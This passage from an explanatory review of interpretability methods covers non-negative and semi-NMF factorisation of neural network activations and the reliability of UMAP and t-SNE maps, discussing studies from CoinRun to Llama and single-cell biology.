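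Many labels were simple, including "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "left edge of box". Four of the 16 contained an "or", such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one of those ended in a question mark. Checking each position in the image separately revealed that the coin factor also responded to a white square in the top left corner, a response the patches had hidden. The square indicates that the character is moving right at full speed. Because NMF treats every position as a separate row, it can put two unrelated patterns in one factor even if they never occur in the same place.

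Hilton and colleagues had more success when they factorised attributions instead of activations. An attribution measures how much an activation raises or lowers the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive parts and the negative parts, with their signs removed, in separate rows. With only four factors, they found buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and characters moving right. Factorising attributions gives little weight to a channel that is very active but has no effect on the estimate.

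They then tested two factors by removing them. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a factor, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}$$

removes everything along its direction. They built this matrix into the next layer's weights and ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels that failed because of each obstacle.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
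|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw factor | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy factor | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

This is strong evidence that the labels were right and that the network uses these factors. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the last number. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.2% of levels because of them, so it must also detect buzzsaws in ways the factor does not include.

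The factors were also close to one-hot, meaning each consisted almost entirely of one channel. Removing a factor was roughly the same as removing a channel. In this layer, NMF mainly served to pick out which of the 32 channels to read.

The researchers found features in the other four convolutional layers much harder to interpret. In unusual frames, the factors often missed a large part of the attribution, probably because rare frames have little influence on a factorisation that counts every frame equally.

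The result also depended on the amount of training data. Two researchers judged whether eight factors were interpretable in networks trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they rated 20% of the factors interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network was trained on. Still, the difference is large, and it suggests that factors may be uninterpretable because the network has memorised its data rather than because NMF has failed.

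### Looking for concepts nobody has named

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) mostly used linear probes to look for concepts that people already have, such as king safety. Probes can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for, so the researchers also applied NMF, which doesn't need labels, to the activations of each layer. They identified factors related to the choice of move.

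McGrath and colleagues call their NMF analysis preliminary and published the factors online for others to examine. The method is limited because someone still has to look at a factor and recognise what it means. If AlphaZero had a concept that no chess player shares, NMF might isolate it perfectly and we might still count the factor as uninterpretable.

### Negative activations in transformers

The MLP activations in transformers have a privileged basis, but most transformers don't use ReLU, so their activations can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow. The open-source library Ecco therefore replaces negative values with zero. Its *NMF* tool combines the neurons of all layers in one table and shows how active each factor is at each token of a text. In the documentation's example, the tool reduces the roughly 18,000 neurons of DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, to 32 factors. The tool is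 useful for a first look, but its documentation doesn't specify how many factors make sense.

Clipping negative values to zero barely changes any single value in GPT-2, since GELU never goes below about −0.17. It works much worse for the gated MLPs in newer models, where a value of −3 may matter as much as a value of 3, and clipping would make the neuron look inactive. We could instead split each neuron into two columns, one for its positive values and one for the absolute values of its negative ones, but this doubles the width of the table and treats the two halves as separate neurons.

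Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan described in 2010, takes another approach. It keeps the weights non-negative but allows the factors to have entries of either sign:

$$X \approx WF, \qquad W \geq 0$$

Each input is still a sum of factors with non-negative weights. If each input could use only one factor, with a weight of 1, semi-NMF would be the same as k-means clustering, and the best factors would be the averages of groups of similar inputs.

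With this change, semi-NMF no longer depends on the axes, and parts can cancel again. If we replace $X$ with $XR$, then $FR$ fits as well as $F$ did before, with the same weights $W$, and no constraint rules it out. In the four-row example, the factors $(2, 1, -1)$ and $(0, 0, 3)$ also reproduce the table exactly, because adding a third of the second factor to the first cancels the −1. The first factor now appears to involve the third neuron, although the two groups are separate.

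Limiting the number of neurons per factor solves both problems. If each factor can have at most two nonzero entries, only the original groups fit the four rows. A limit like this also makes the result depend on the axes again, since a rotation usually turns a list with few nonzero entries into one with many.

### Semi-NMF in language models

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF with such a limit to the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

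1. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the best factors by least squares, with a tiny constant $\lambda$ for numerical stability:

$$F \leftarrow (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,W^\top X$$

2. Keep the factors fixed and update the weights:

$$W \leftarrow W \odot \sqrt{\frac{[XF^\top]_+ + W[FF^\top]_-}{[XF^\top]_- + W[FF^\top]_+}}$$

3. In each factor, keep the largest 1% of entries, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.

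Here $[\cdot]_+$ and $[\cdot]_-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of each entry. Separating them keeps the ratio non-negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the third step leaves about 143 neurons in each factor. In GPT-2 small, whose layers are narrower, it keeps 5%, or about 154 neurons.

The data consisted of just 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts from Neuronpedia. Most of the results use 100 factors per layer.

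#### Do the factors match concepts?

Shafran and colleagues had a language model read the text where each factor had its highest weights and describe it. The model then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. For each sentence, they measured how similar each token's activations were to the factor and kept the highest value. They averaged these values within each set of five, and the score was the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages.

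More than 75% of the factors had a positive score, meaning they matched the fitting sentences better. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.81 means the similarity was about 2.2 times as high for fitting sentences. The scores were about as good as those of large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than those of small SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences.

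#### Do the factors change what the model writes?

For the steering test, they gave the model the words "I think that" and added one factor to its activations at seven strengths, in both directions. Another language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the factor's concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings $c$ and $f$, for the best setting of each factor:

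$$\text{score} = \frac{2cf}{c + f}$$

Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with the same SAEs and with the difference of averages, calculated from 72 sentences that expressed a concept and 72 that did not. Semi-NMF did better than the SAEs in every layer they tested and often matched or beat the difference of averages. Its performance against the difference of averages is more surprising, because that method uses labelled sentences for each concept. They suggest that the difference of averages also picks up other things the labelled sentences have in common, especially in early layers. They did not include PCA, because earlier studies had found that it did worse than SAEs in similar tests.

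Still, the steering was fairly weak. The table gives the average scores in Llama 3.1 8B, including versions that kept more neurons per factor.

| Neurons kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The highest possible score is 2. For perfectly fluent text, a score of 0.45 corresponds to a concept rating of only about 0.25. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.32 in layer 23, so some factors steered the model much better than others.

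The comparison with public SAEs is also somewhat uneven. Shafran and colleagues picked 100 SAE features at random from each layer, and some of those may represent things that are hard to express after "I think that", whereas the semi-NMF factors came from sentences written to illustrate particular concepts. The small SAEs saw the same sentences, but 100 features and 200 sentences suit an SAE poorly, and the researchers report that training was unstable. The results are good evidence for using semi-NMF when there is little data, but they don't show whether it would beat an SAE at cataloguing everything in a layer.

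The table is also the closest test here of whether the neuron axes matter, because the limit on neurons is the only step that depends on them. A stricter limit improved steering in every layer but one, where 5% and 10% tied. The evidence for detecting concepts is mixed, since keeping 10% did slightly better than 1% in four of six layers. A more direct test would be to rotate the activations at random, rerun the method and measure how far the scores fall.

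### Neurons that several days share

Each factor is a short list of neurons, so we can check whether related factors use the same ones. Shafran and colleagues did this for the days of the week. The factors for the seven days shared many neurons, and each also had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays.

They then amplified different sets of these neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured how the model's scores for the names of the days changed.

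| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Changes for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Only Monday's | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Only Tuesday's | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only Wednesday's | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Only Thursday's | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Only Friday's | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Only Saturday's | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Only Sunday's | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the neurons that all seven days share raised every day's score by 4.7 to 6.0. These neurons seem to represent "a day of the week", while the others seem to determine which day it is.

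This complements the circle of days that Engels and colleagues found with PCA. If we run PCA only on vectors for days of the week, centring subtracts whatever the seven days have in common, including the shared neurons, so the plot shows only how the days differ. Semi-NMF keeps the shared part, but we can't see from a list of neurons that the days form a circle.

Shafran and colleagues looked for similar patterns elsewhere by factorising the factors, reducing 500 to 200 broader ones. They then linked each broad factor to the narrow ones it was built from. On average, amplifying a broad factor in Llama 3.1 8B promoted 46% of the tokens that its narrow factors promoted most, compared with 5% for unrelated factors. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 37% and 0%.

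They take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy comes from the model rather than the method, which seems too strong a conclusion. The method builds broad factors that add up to the narrow ones, so linked factors will tend to share neurons, and probably effects, in any model. Comparing them with unrelated factors is therefore a weak test. A stronger test would give each broad factor the same overlap in neurons with its narrow factors, but choose the shared neurons at random.

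Shafran and colleagues also list limits of their work. Their benchmarks used fewer than 500 factors, and they expect reaching thousands to take more engineering. They used a language model to rate the text, although its ratings agreed well with people's on a sample of 50 (rank correlation 0.8). They note that the multiplicative updates are hard to extend, for example with extra penalties.

### How many factors?

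Changing the number of components $k$ can change every NMF factor, whereas PCA's first component stays the same. In the four-row example, the best single NMF factor is proportional to $(2, 1, 1)$. It mixes the two groups and leaves 31% of the sum of squares unexplained. Two factors bring the error to zero. Three also give zero error, but NMF may then return the three neurons separately, which no longer shows that the first two are active together.

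The error of the best fit never goes up when we add factors, so a low error doesn't mean that $k$ is right. People often plot the error for several values of $k$ and look for the point where it stops falling quickly. A stricter check is to hide some entries of the table, fit the factors to the rest and predict the hidden entries. The predictions get worse once extra factors only fit noise.

We should also read the factors at each value of $k$. Shafran and colleagues found that more factors usually improved concept detection, but in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B the scores fell as $k$ rose from 100 to 400. They suggest that $k$ may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer, at least for the sentences they used.

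### Would another run give the same factors?

NMF's updates can settle on different factors depending on the random numbers they start from. Ecco always uses the same random seed, so two people get the same factors from the same text. Another seed might give different ones, so this agreement doesn't show that the factors are reliable.

Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the starting values and found similar scores. For steering in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores were 0.45 with random values, 0.47 with k-means and 0.41 with a method based on the singular value decomposition. Starting from k-means also took fewer than half as many steps as starting at random. But runs with similar average scores can still produce quite different factors. We can check for this by running the method with perhaps ten seeds and pairing each factor with its most similar counterpart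 in the other runs, and then interpret only the factors that recur.

Some ambiguity would remain even if every run found a perfect fit. Doubling a factor and halving its weights leaves the fit unchanged, but this is harmless and easy to fix by giving all factors the same length. A more serious ambiguity arises when different groups of neurons fit equally well. For example, the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ can be fitted perfectly using either themselves or $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ as factors. The first pair describes two overlapping groups and the second describes two separate neurons, and the data don't determine which description is right.

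The four-row example doesn't have this problem because two of its inputs contain only the first group, one contains only the second, and the zeros prevent either factor from spreading further. With real activations, it is therefore worth checking whether each factor has some inputs where it appears almost alone and some neurons that are nearly inactive without it. We can also run NMF twice more, once with a penalty favouring factors with few neurons and once with a penalty favouring inputs with few factors. If a factor changes a lot between these runs, its exact list of neurons depends on our choice of penalty as well as on the network.

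## How does UMAP map activations, and how much of the map can be trusted?

UMAP returns only two numbers for each input, its position on a map, whereas PCA and NMF return directions or groups of neurons that we can locate in the network. UMAP is designed to put inputs with similar activations next to each other. Because it can bend and cut the data to do so, it often separates groups that overlap in a PCA plot. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), who introduced the method in *UMAP*, point out that the map's axes have no specific meaning and recommend PCA or NMF to anyone who needs to interpret the dimensions.

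### Turning activations into a graph

UMAP starts by finding the $k$ nearest neighbours of each row $x_i$ of the activation matrix, usually by Euclidean distance. It then draws an edge from $x_i$ to each neighbour $x_j$, with the weight

$$w_{i \to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max\big(0,\ d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i\big)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two rows and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP chooses the local scale $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that the weights of the point's $k$ edges add up to $\log_2 k$.

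Suppose $k$ is 4, so the weights have to add up to 2. The table shows three points with very different surroundings.

| Point | Distances to its neighbours | $\rho_i$ | $\sigma_i$ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a dense region | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |
| In a sparse region | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10 | 16.4 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |
| Far from everything | 101, 102, 103, 104 | 101 | 1.64 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |

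All three points get the same weights. McInnes and colleagues justify the local scale by assuming that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, so a region looks sparse only because the surface is stretched there. If that assumption is wrong, UMAP discards real information about how dense a region is and how isolated a point is.

The two directions of an edge usually have different weights. If $x_i$ gives $x_j$ a weight of $a$ and $x_j$ gives $x_i$ a weight of $b$, UMAP merges them into

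$$w_{ij} = a + b - ab$$

Weights of 0.8 and 0.5 merge to 0.9, which is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens if their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. In the table, the edge from the isolated point to its nearest neighbour has a weight of 1. The neighbour probably has closer points to connect to, so the weight in the other direction is 0. The merged weight is still $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, which makes the outlier's edge as strong as any in the data.

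From here on, UMAP uses only the graph. Rotating the activations doesn't change the graph if the distance is Euclidean, but it can with other distances. For example, the Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, so the point $(1, 1)$ is 2 from the origin, but about 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation.

### Placing the points

UMAP now looks for positions $y_i$ in the plane that reproduce the graph. It measures how strongly two points are connected on the map by

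$$\Phi(y_i, y_j) = \frac{1}{1 + a\,\|y_i - y_j\|^{2b}}$$

which is close to 1 for points that are close together and close to 0 for distant ones. (The constants $a$ and $b$ here have nothing to do with the edge weights above.) The best positions are those that minimise

$$-\sum_{i<j} \Big[ w_{ij} \log \Phi(y_i, y_j) + (1 - w_{ij}) \log\big(1 - \Phi(y_i, y_j)\big) \Big]$$

The first term pulls connected points together, and the second pushes apart points with a weak edge or none. UMAP samples pairs because there are too many to process them all. It picks each edge with a probability equal to its weight and moves the edge's two points closer together, then pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points. The steps get smaller until the layout settles.

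We can work out how strong these forces are from the slopes of the two logarithms. With $a = b = 1$ and two points a distance $D$ apart on the map, they are

$$\text{pull} = \frac{2D}{1 + D^2} \qquad\qquad \text{push} = \frac{2}{D\,(1 + D^2)}$$

At a distance of 1, the pull and the push are both 1. At a distance of 10, the pull is about 0.2 and the push only about 0.002. Once two clusters without edges between them have moved apart, very little force acts to change the distance between them. It also makes no difference whether the clusters were quite far or extremely far apart in activation space, because the edge weights between them are zero in both cases.

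The layout also needs starting positions. UMAP normally calculates them by spectral initialisation, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph to give strongly connected points similar coordinates.

### What the two main settings do

The number of neighbours $k$ sets the scale of the structure that UMAP captures. A small $k$ shows fine detail but tends to break the map into many pieces, while a large $k$ shows broader structure and averages out the detail. The minimum distance determines $a$ and $b$, which control how tightly points can pack together on the map. McInnes and colleagues consider the minimum distance an essentially aesthetic setting.

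To illustrate these effects, they sampled random points evenly from a cube, so the data had no clusters. With few neighbours, UMAP showed structure that wasn't there, because it treated chance variation in the spacing of the points as meaningful. They compare this to people seeing constellations among the stars. The effect shrinks as the number of points grows. They also advise care with fewer than about 500 rows, where UMAP's approximations can lead to poor layouts. Many sets of prompts in interpretability are smaller than that, including the 354 statements that Marks and Tegmark plotted with PCA.

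The older method t-SNE also gives each point its own scale and concentrates on near neighbours. It turns distances into probabilities that add up to 1 over all pairs, whereas UMAP treats each edge separately. UMAP's clusters are usually more compact and have more white space between them. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, note that t-SNE produces maps very similar to UMAP's if we multiply its attractive forces by a constant. How compact the clusters look therefore depends partly on the method.

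### The Activation Atlas

The best-known use of UMAP in interpretability is *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which presents a set of maps of activations in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues had already used NMF to split GoogLeNet's activations into groups, but those groups described one image at a time. Carter and colleagues wanted an overview of everything a layer represents.

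1. They ran one million random images from ImageNet, the network's training data, through the network. From each image they saved the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges. This gave a table with a million rows and, for a middle layer, about 512 columns.
2. UMAP placed the rows in the plane.
3. They laid a grid over the plane and averaged the activation vectors in each cell.
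4. For each cell, they synthesised an image that produces activations similar to the average.

The last step starts from an arbitrary image and changes it gradually to increase

$$\frac{(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v})^{n+1}}{(\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|)^{n}}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the cell's average and $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector of the image so far. With $n = 0$, this is an ordinary dot product, which an image can increase just by activating the layer strongly. Larger values of $n$ put more emphasis on matching the direction of $\mathbf{v}$. Carter and colleagues also labelled each cell with the class it most supports, using the gradient of the class score as in the earlier work with NMF.

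The map of a middle layer is made up of small pictures. Those at the top left show eyes, fur and noses of mammals. Further down, they show animal backs, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and water. The opposite side has patterns that resemble text, with people above them, and another region has round fruit arranged mostly by colour. A later layer is closer to the network's final classes. For example, the middle layer has separate areas for sand and water that both support the class "sandbar", while the later layer has a single area that combines them.

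Readers can follow paths through the map, such as one from a single person to a crowd. Carter and colleagues warn that they drew these paths on the finished map and don't know what they correspond to in the original activation space. A path that looks smooth on the map might jump around in that space.

### The baseball and the whale

Their most memorable result came from a different layout, which compared two classes using the activations that contributed most to either one. An activation's horizontal position showed which class it favoured, and t-SNE determined only its vertical position. They used t-SNE instead of UMAP because it had generally given them better results on activations for a single class.

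When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the synthesised pictures on the shark side looked like both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for both. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as a great white shark. With a larger baseball, it classified the image as "baseball". They also found that an air tank in a picture of a scuba diver activated features that support "steam locomotive".

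To see how reliable such tricks are, they tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. About two in five images switched to the target class, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also tested a patch of random noise to check that the patches weren't merely covering up the original object.

The pasted images are good evidence that the network confuses the two things, while the layout helped the researchers think of the test. They acknowledge that not every comparison reveals a working patch and that they tried only one network.

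The atlas has several limits, most of which Carter and colleagues describe. It can only show activations that occur in the sampled images, so a photograph of something absent from ImageNet may produce activations that the map doesn't contain, but a sample of 100,000 was often large enough. Two atlases are hard to compare, even for neighbouring layers, because similar features appear in unrelated places. Changing UMAP's settings or the size of the grid cells can change the result considerably. The atlas shows which combinations of neurons occur, but not how those combinations are built up.

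Averaging the activations in each cell is a further weakness, because UMAP may put dissimilar activations in the same cell. Their average may be a vector that no image produces, and the picture synthesised from it may show a mixture that the network never represents. Grouping the vectors with k-means in the original space would avoid this, since each group's average is close to real activations. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and other clustering methods, but found the pictures less interpretable. Interpretability is a reasonable basis for choosing a display, but it doesn't show which method describes the layer more accurately.

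### Maps of features and maps of inputs

Each point in the atlas started as an input. In language models, researchers have also used UMAP to map the features of a sparse autoencoder, so it's important to know whether the points on a map come from inputs or represent features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made a map of features in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Each row of UMAP's input table is one feature's direction in activation space, so each point on the map is a feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features whose points are close together have similar directions, but they aren't necessarily active on the same inputs.

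A crowded region on a map of features may only mean that the SAE split one topic into many features, whereas on a map of inputs it may mean that the data contains many similar inputs. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, so most points on a map of all its features would have no known meaning.

In *VISTA*, White (2024) mapped inputs instead, to check descriptions that a language model had written for individual SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, he took the 4,000 of 200,000 image captions that activated it most and represented each caption by its activations on all the SAE's features. He then mapped the captions with UMAP, using a distance that combined the angle between two captions' vectors with the difference in how strongly they activated the chosen feature. An image generator turned the map into a large picture.

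One feature had the description "references to muscle-related subjects and terminology". Part of its map showed muscles, but about 40% of the captions were unrelated and clustered around words beginning with "m", such as "mustache", "mystic" and "mossy". White suggests that such words activate the feature weakly, so someone who read only the top 20 captions could easily have missed them. Another feature's description was about legal and financial obligations, but its map contained phrases such as "sunset or sunrise" and "medieval or fantasy". White points out that this description may not be wrong, because it came from different text and image captions rarely mention debt.

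White also measured how many of each caption's nearest neighbours stayed the same on the map, and subtracted the share expected by chance. For the muscle feature, the result was 0.273 when he counted the nearest 5% of captions as neighbours, which means that about 32% of the 200 neighbours stayed the same, compared with 5% for random positions. On the other two maps he describes in detail, the best results were 0.129 and 0.099. The maps were much better than chance, but most of the neighbours were wrong. His finding about words beginning with "m" doesn't depend on the exact layout, because it can be checked by reading the captions.

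### The starting positions shape the whole map

McInnes and colleagues suggested that UMAP captures more of the data's large-scale structure than t-SNE does, and others made the same claim about biological data. Kobak and Linderman suspected that the difference came from the starting positions. The standard software started UMAP from a spectral layout and t-SNE from random positions.

They first tried t-SNE and UMAP on 7,000 points from a circle with a little noise. Starting from random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both produced a circle when given an informative start. They then repeated an earlier comparison on three large sets of biological measurements. The table gives the correlation between distances in the original space and on the map, and a measure of whether a random subsample produces the same layout as the full data.

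| Method | Starting positions | Preservation of distances | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | Spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP | Random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE | PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE | Random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

The points' starting positions affect the map much more than the choice between UMAP and t-SNE. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) reports that UMAP gave substantially worse maps from random starting positions, even after it had converged, and that no change of settings fixed them. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which UMAP's optimisation mostly refines the spectral layout locally, so it preserves a good large-scale arrangement but can't create one.

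The table also shows that a reproducible map can still be inaccurate. On the third dataset, t-SNE produced nearly the same layout each time (0.92), but distances on the map correlated at only 0.28 with the real ones. Runs that start from the same arrangement tend to put the clusters in similar places, even if that arrangement is wrong.

### Are the neighbours right?

UMAP is designed to preserve neighbours, so the fairest test is how well it does that. The most detailed measurements come from single-cell biology, where each row of the data is a cell and each column is a gene's activity. Like activation matrices, these tables have thousands of columns, but we can't assume the results carry over exactly to activations.

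Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7 for both UMAP and t-SNE, which means that cells typically kept fewer than about 14 of their 30 neighbours. Part of the loss came from reducing the data with PCA first, but using UMAP without PCA often made the overlap worse.

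The map preserved larger structures no better. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance, both in the original space and on the map. The correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.4, and sometimes the order was reversed.

They also built Picasso, a method that arranges cells in any shape, including an elephant. On two measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

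Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures only concern distances, which UMAP and t-SNE don't try to preserve. They added measures including the share of each cell's 10 nearest neighbours that the map keeps and how well we can guess a cell's type from its neighbours on the map.

| Measure | UMAP and t-SNE | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
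|---|---|---|
| Original neighbours kept | 15% to 40% | Below 5% |
| Cell type guessed correctly | Above 90% | Below 62% |

So the elephant is clearly a worse map. Lause and colleagues take the numbers to mean that UMAP often replaces a cell's exact neighbours with other cells from the same vicinity. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could favour methods that draw clusters. The team therefore repeated the test on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

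The two groups disagree more about what the maps are for than about the facts. Lause and colleagues accept that the maps distort distances and advise against using map positions in further calculations, but they still recommend the maps for forming hypotheses to test in the original space. The two groups' results conflict on one point, how well a cell's label can be guessed from the map. Chari and Pachter found the map consistently worse for this than higher-dimensional data, while Lause and colleagues found it as good or better. They used partly different datasets and different numbers of neighbours, which may explain the conflict.

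For activations, this suggests that we can use a point's surroundings to guess what kind of input it is, but shouldn't treat the nearest point on the map as the most similar input. The real nearest neighbours are easy to look up in the activation matrix.

### Sizes, gaps and islands

The area of a cluster on the map is weak evidence of how varied its inputs are. The local scale gave the dense and sparse points in our table the same weights, so a tight cluster and one ten times wider can have identical graphs and end up the same size on the map. If a map shows a small cluster for French text and a large one for code, the reason may be that the sample contained more code.

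Gaps between clusters are just as hard to interpret. Some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions, since at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, compared with 4,097 points in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If a layer represented ten topics by ten perpendicular directions of equal strength, the ten cluster centres would all be equally far apart, but any two-dimensional map would have to place some closer together than others. Chari and Pachter compared small groups of cells that were all equally close to each other with groups that were all equally far apart, and found that both kinds were scattered in the same way on the map.

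Even a clear gap on the map is weak evidence that two groups are well separated in the original data. Suppose the typical distance is 2 within a cluster and 10 between clusters, and we add 100 to the distance between every pair of points. The typical distance between clusters was five times the distance within them, and is now only 8% larger. UMAP still draws the same map, because each point keeps the same nearest neighbours and each $\rho_i$ rises by 100, so no edge weight changes. Noise in many dimensions has a similar effect on real data, because it makes all distances larger and more alike.

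*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves a closely related result for t-SNE. Any t-SNE map with clear clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are separated as weakly as we like. In one of its examples, the map has two obvious clusters even though all the original distances are nearly equal. We therefore can't judge how strongly clusters are separated by looking at the map, although the islands on it can still be real, since real clusters may be weakly separated.

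UMAP can also split continuous data into separate clusters. Chari and Pachter tested it on the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. At some settings, UMAP broke the sheet into pieces instead of unrolling it. In a map of activations, a gradual property, such as how formal a text is, might therefore appear as two or three distinct groups.

People also commonly use UMAP to judge whether two sets of points overlap, such as activations from harmful and harmless prompts. Chari and Pachter give an example where this fails. Two methods of merging datasets of cells mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but the cells looked well mixed in the UMAP map for one method and separated in the map for the other.

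*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of published analyses, found that researchers commonly interpreted distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them. But it cites evidence that UMAP and t-SNE are the most suitable methods for finding clusters, and criticises the widespread use of PCA for that purpose. UMAP is a reasonable way to find candidate clusters, as long as we then check them in the original space.

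### How to check a map

#### Several seeds and settings

We should make the map several times with different random seeds and numbers of neighbours, and only interpret what appears in most versions. When Chari and Pachter used 5 neighbours instead of 50, different groups of cells seemed to exist in only one of two experimental conditions. Runs with the same starting positions tend to agree, so it's also worth trying both PCA and spectral starting positions.

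Recent work suggests that this check still matters. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (2026) made five UMAP maps of the same single-cell data, all from a spectral start, and found that they agreed poorly on which points were neighbours. It suggests that data with many independent dimensions has many different layouts that fit about equally well, which could easily apply to activations too. *ibUMAP* (2026) describes a new way of running the optimisation that kept neighbours more consistent between runs than the standard software did on 58 of 66 datasets. But clusters calculated from the map could still change between runs even when the overall layout looked much the same.

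#### Overlap with the original neighbours

For each input $i$, let $N_i$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in the activation matrix and $M_i$ its $k$ nearest on the map. The average overlap over all $n$ inputs is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_i \cap M_i|}{k}$$

Random positions would give an overlap of about $k/(n-1)$, so we should subtract this baseline or report it alongside the measured overlap. The overlap can differ a lot between regions of the map, so it helps to colour each point by its own overlap. Points with almost no overlap are in misleading places, even if the average is high.

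#### Clustering before the projection

Clusters computed from the two map coordinates reflect all the distortions above, even though the islands are clear. It is better to cluster the original activations, or their first few dozen principal components, and use the map only to display the result.

*Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) applies this check and the previous two to a table describing 100 cities. It divides the cities into seven clusters in the original space and compares other clusterings with these using the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Over 54 combinations of UMAP settings and seeds, between 52% and 60% of the ten nearest neighbours on the map matched those in the original space, after a correction for chance. Clusters from the maps had an index of 0.34 to 0.61, compared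 with 0.82 for clusters from 31 principal components.

Clustering in the original space isn't a definitive reference either. In the same study, the index fell to 0.50 with a different distance and clustering method, and to 0.29 when the table recorded only whether each pattern was present. A group of activations is more convincing if it also appears after changes like these.

We also can't use the map to independently confirm the clusters if both come from the same neighbour graph, because the clusters will then look tidy on the map even if the graph describes the data poorly. Chari and Pachter point out that the common software for single-cell data uses the same graph for both.

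#### A map of structureless data

The last check is to run UMAP with the same settings on data that has no clusters and the same number of rows. For activations, random Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance matrix as the real table works well. It has the same principal components and the same variance along each, and rotation affects it in the same way. If its map also breaks into islands, the islands on the real map aren't evidence of clusters. Shuffling each column separately is simpler, but it is too weak a control here too, because it removes all the correlations between units.

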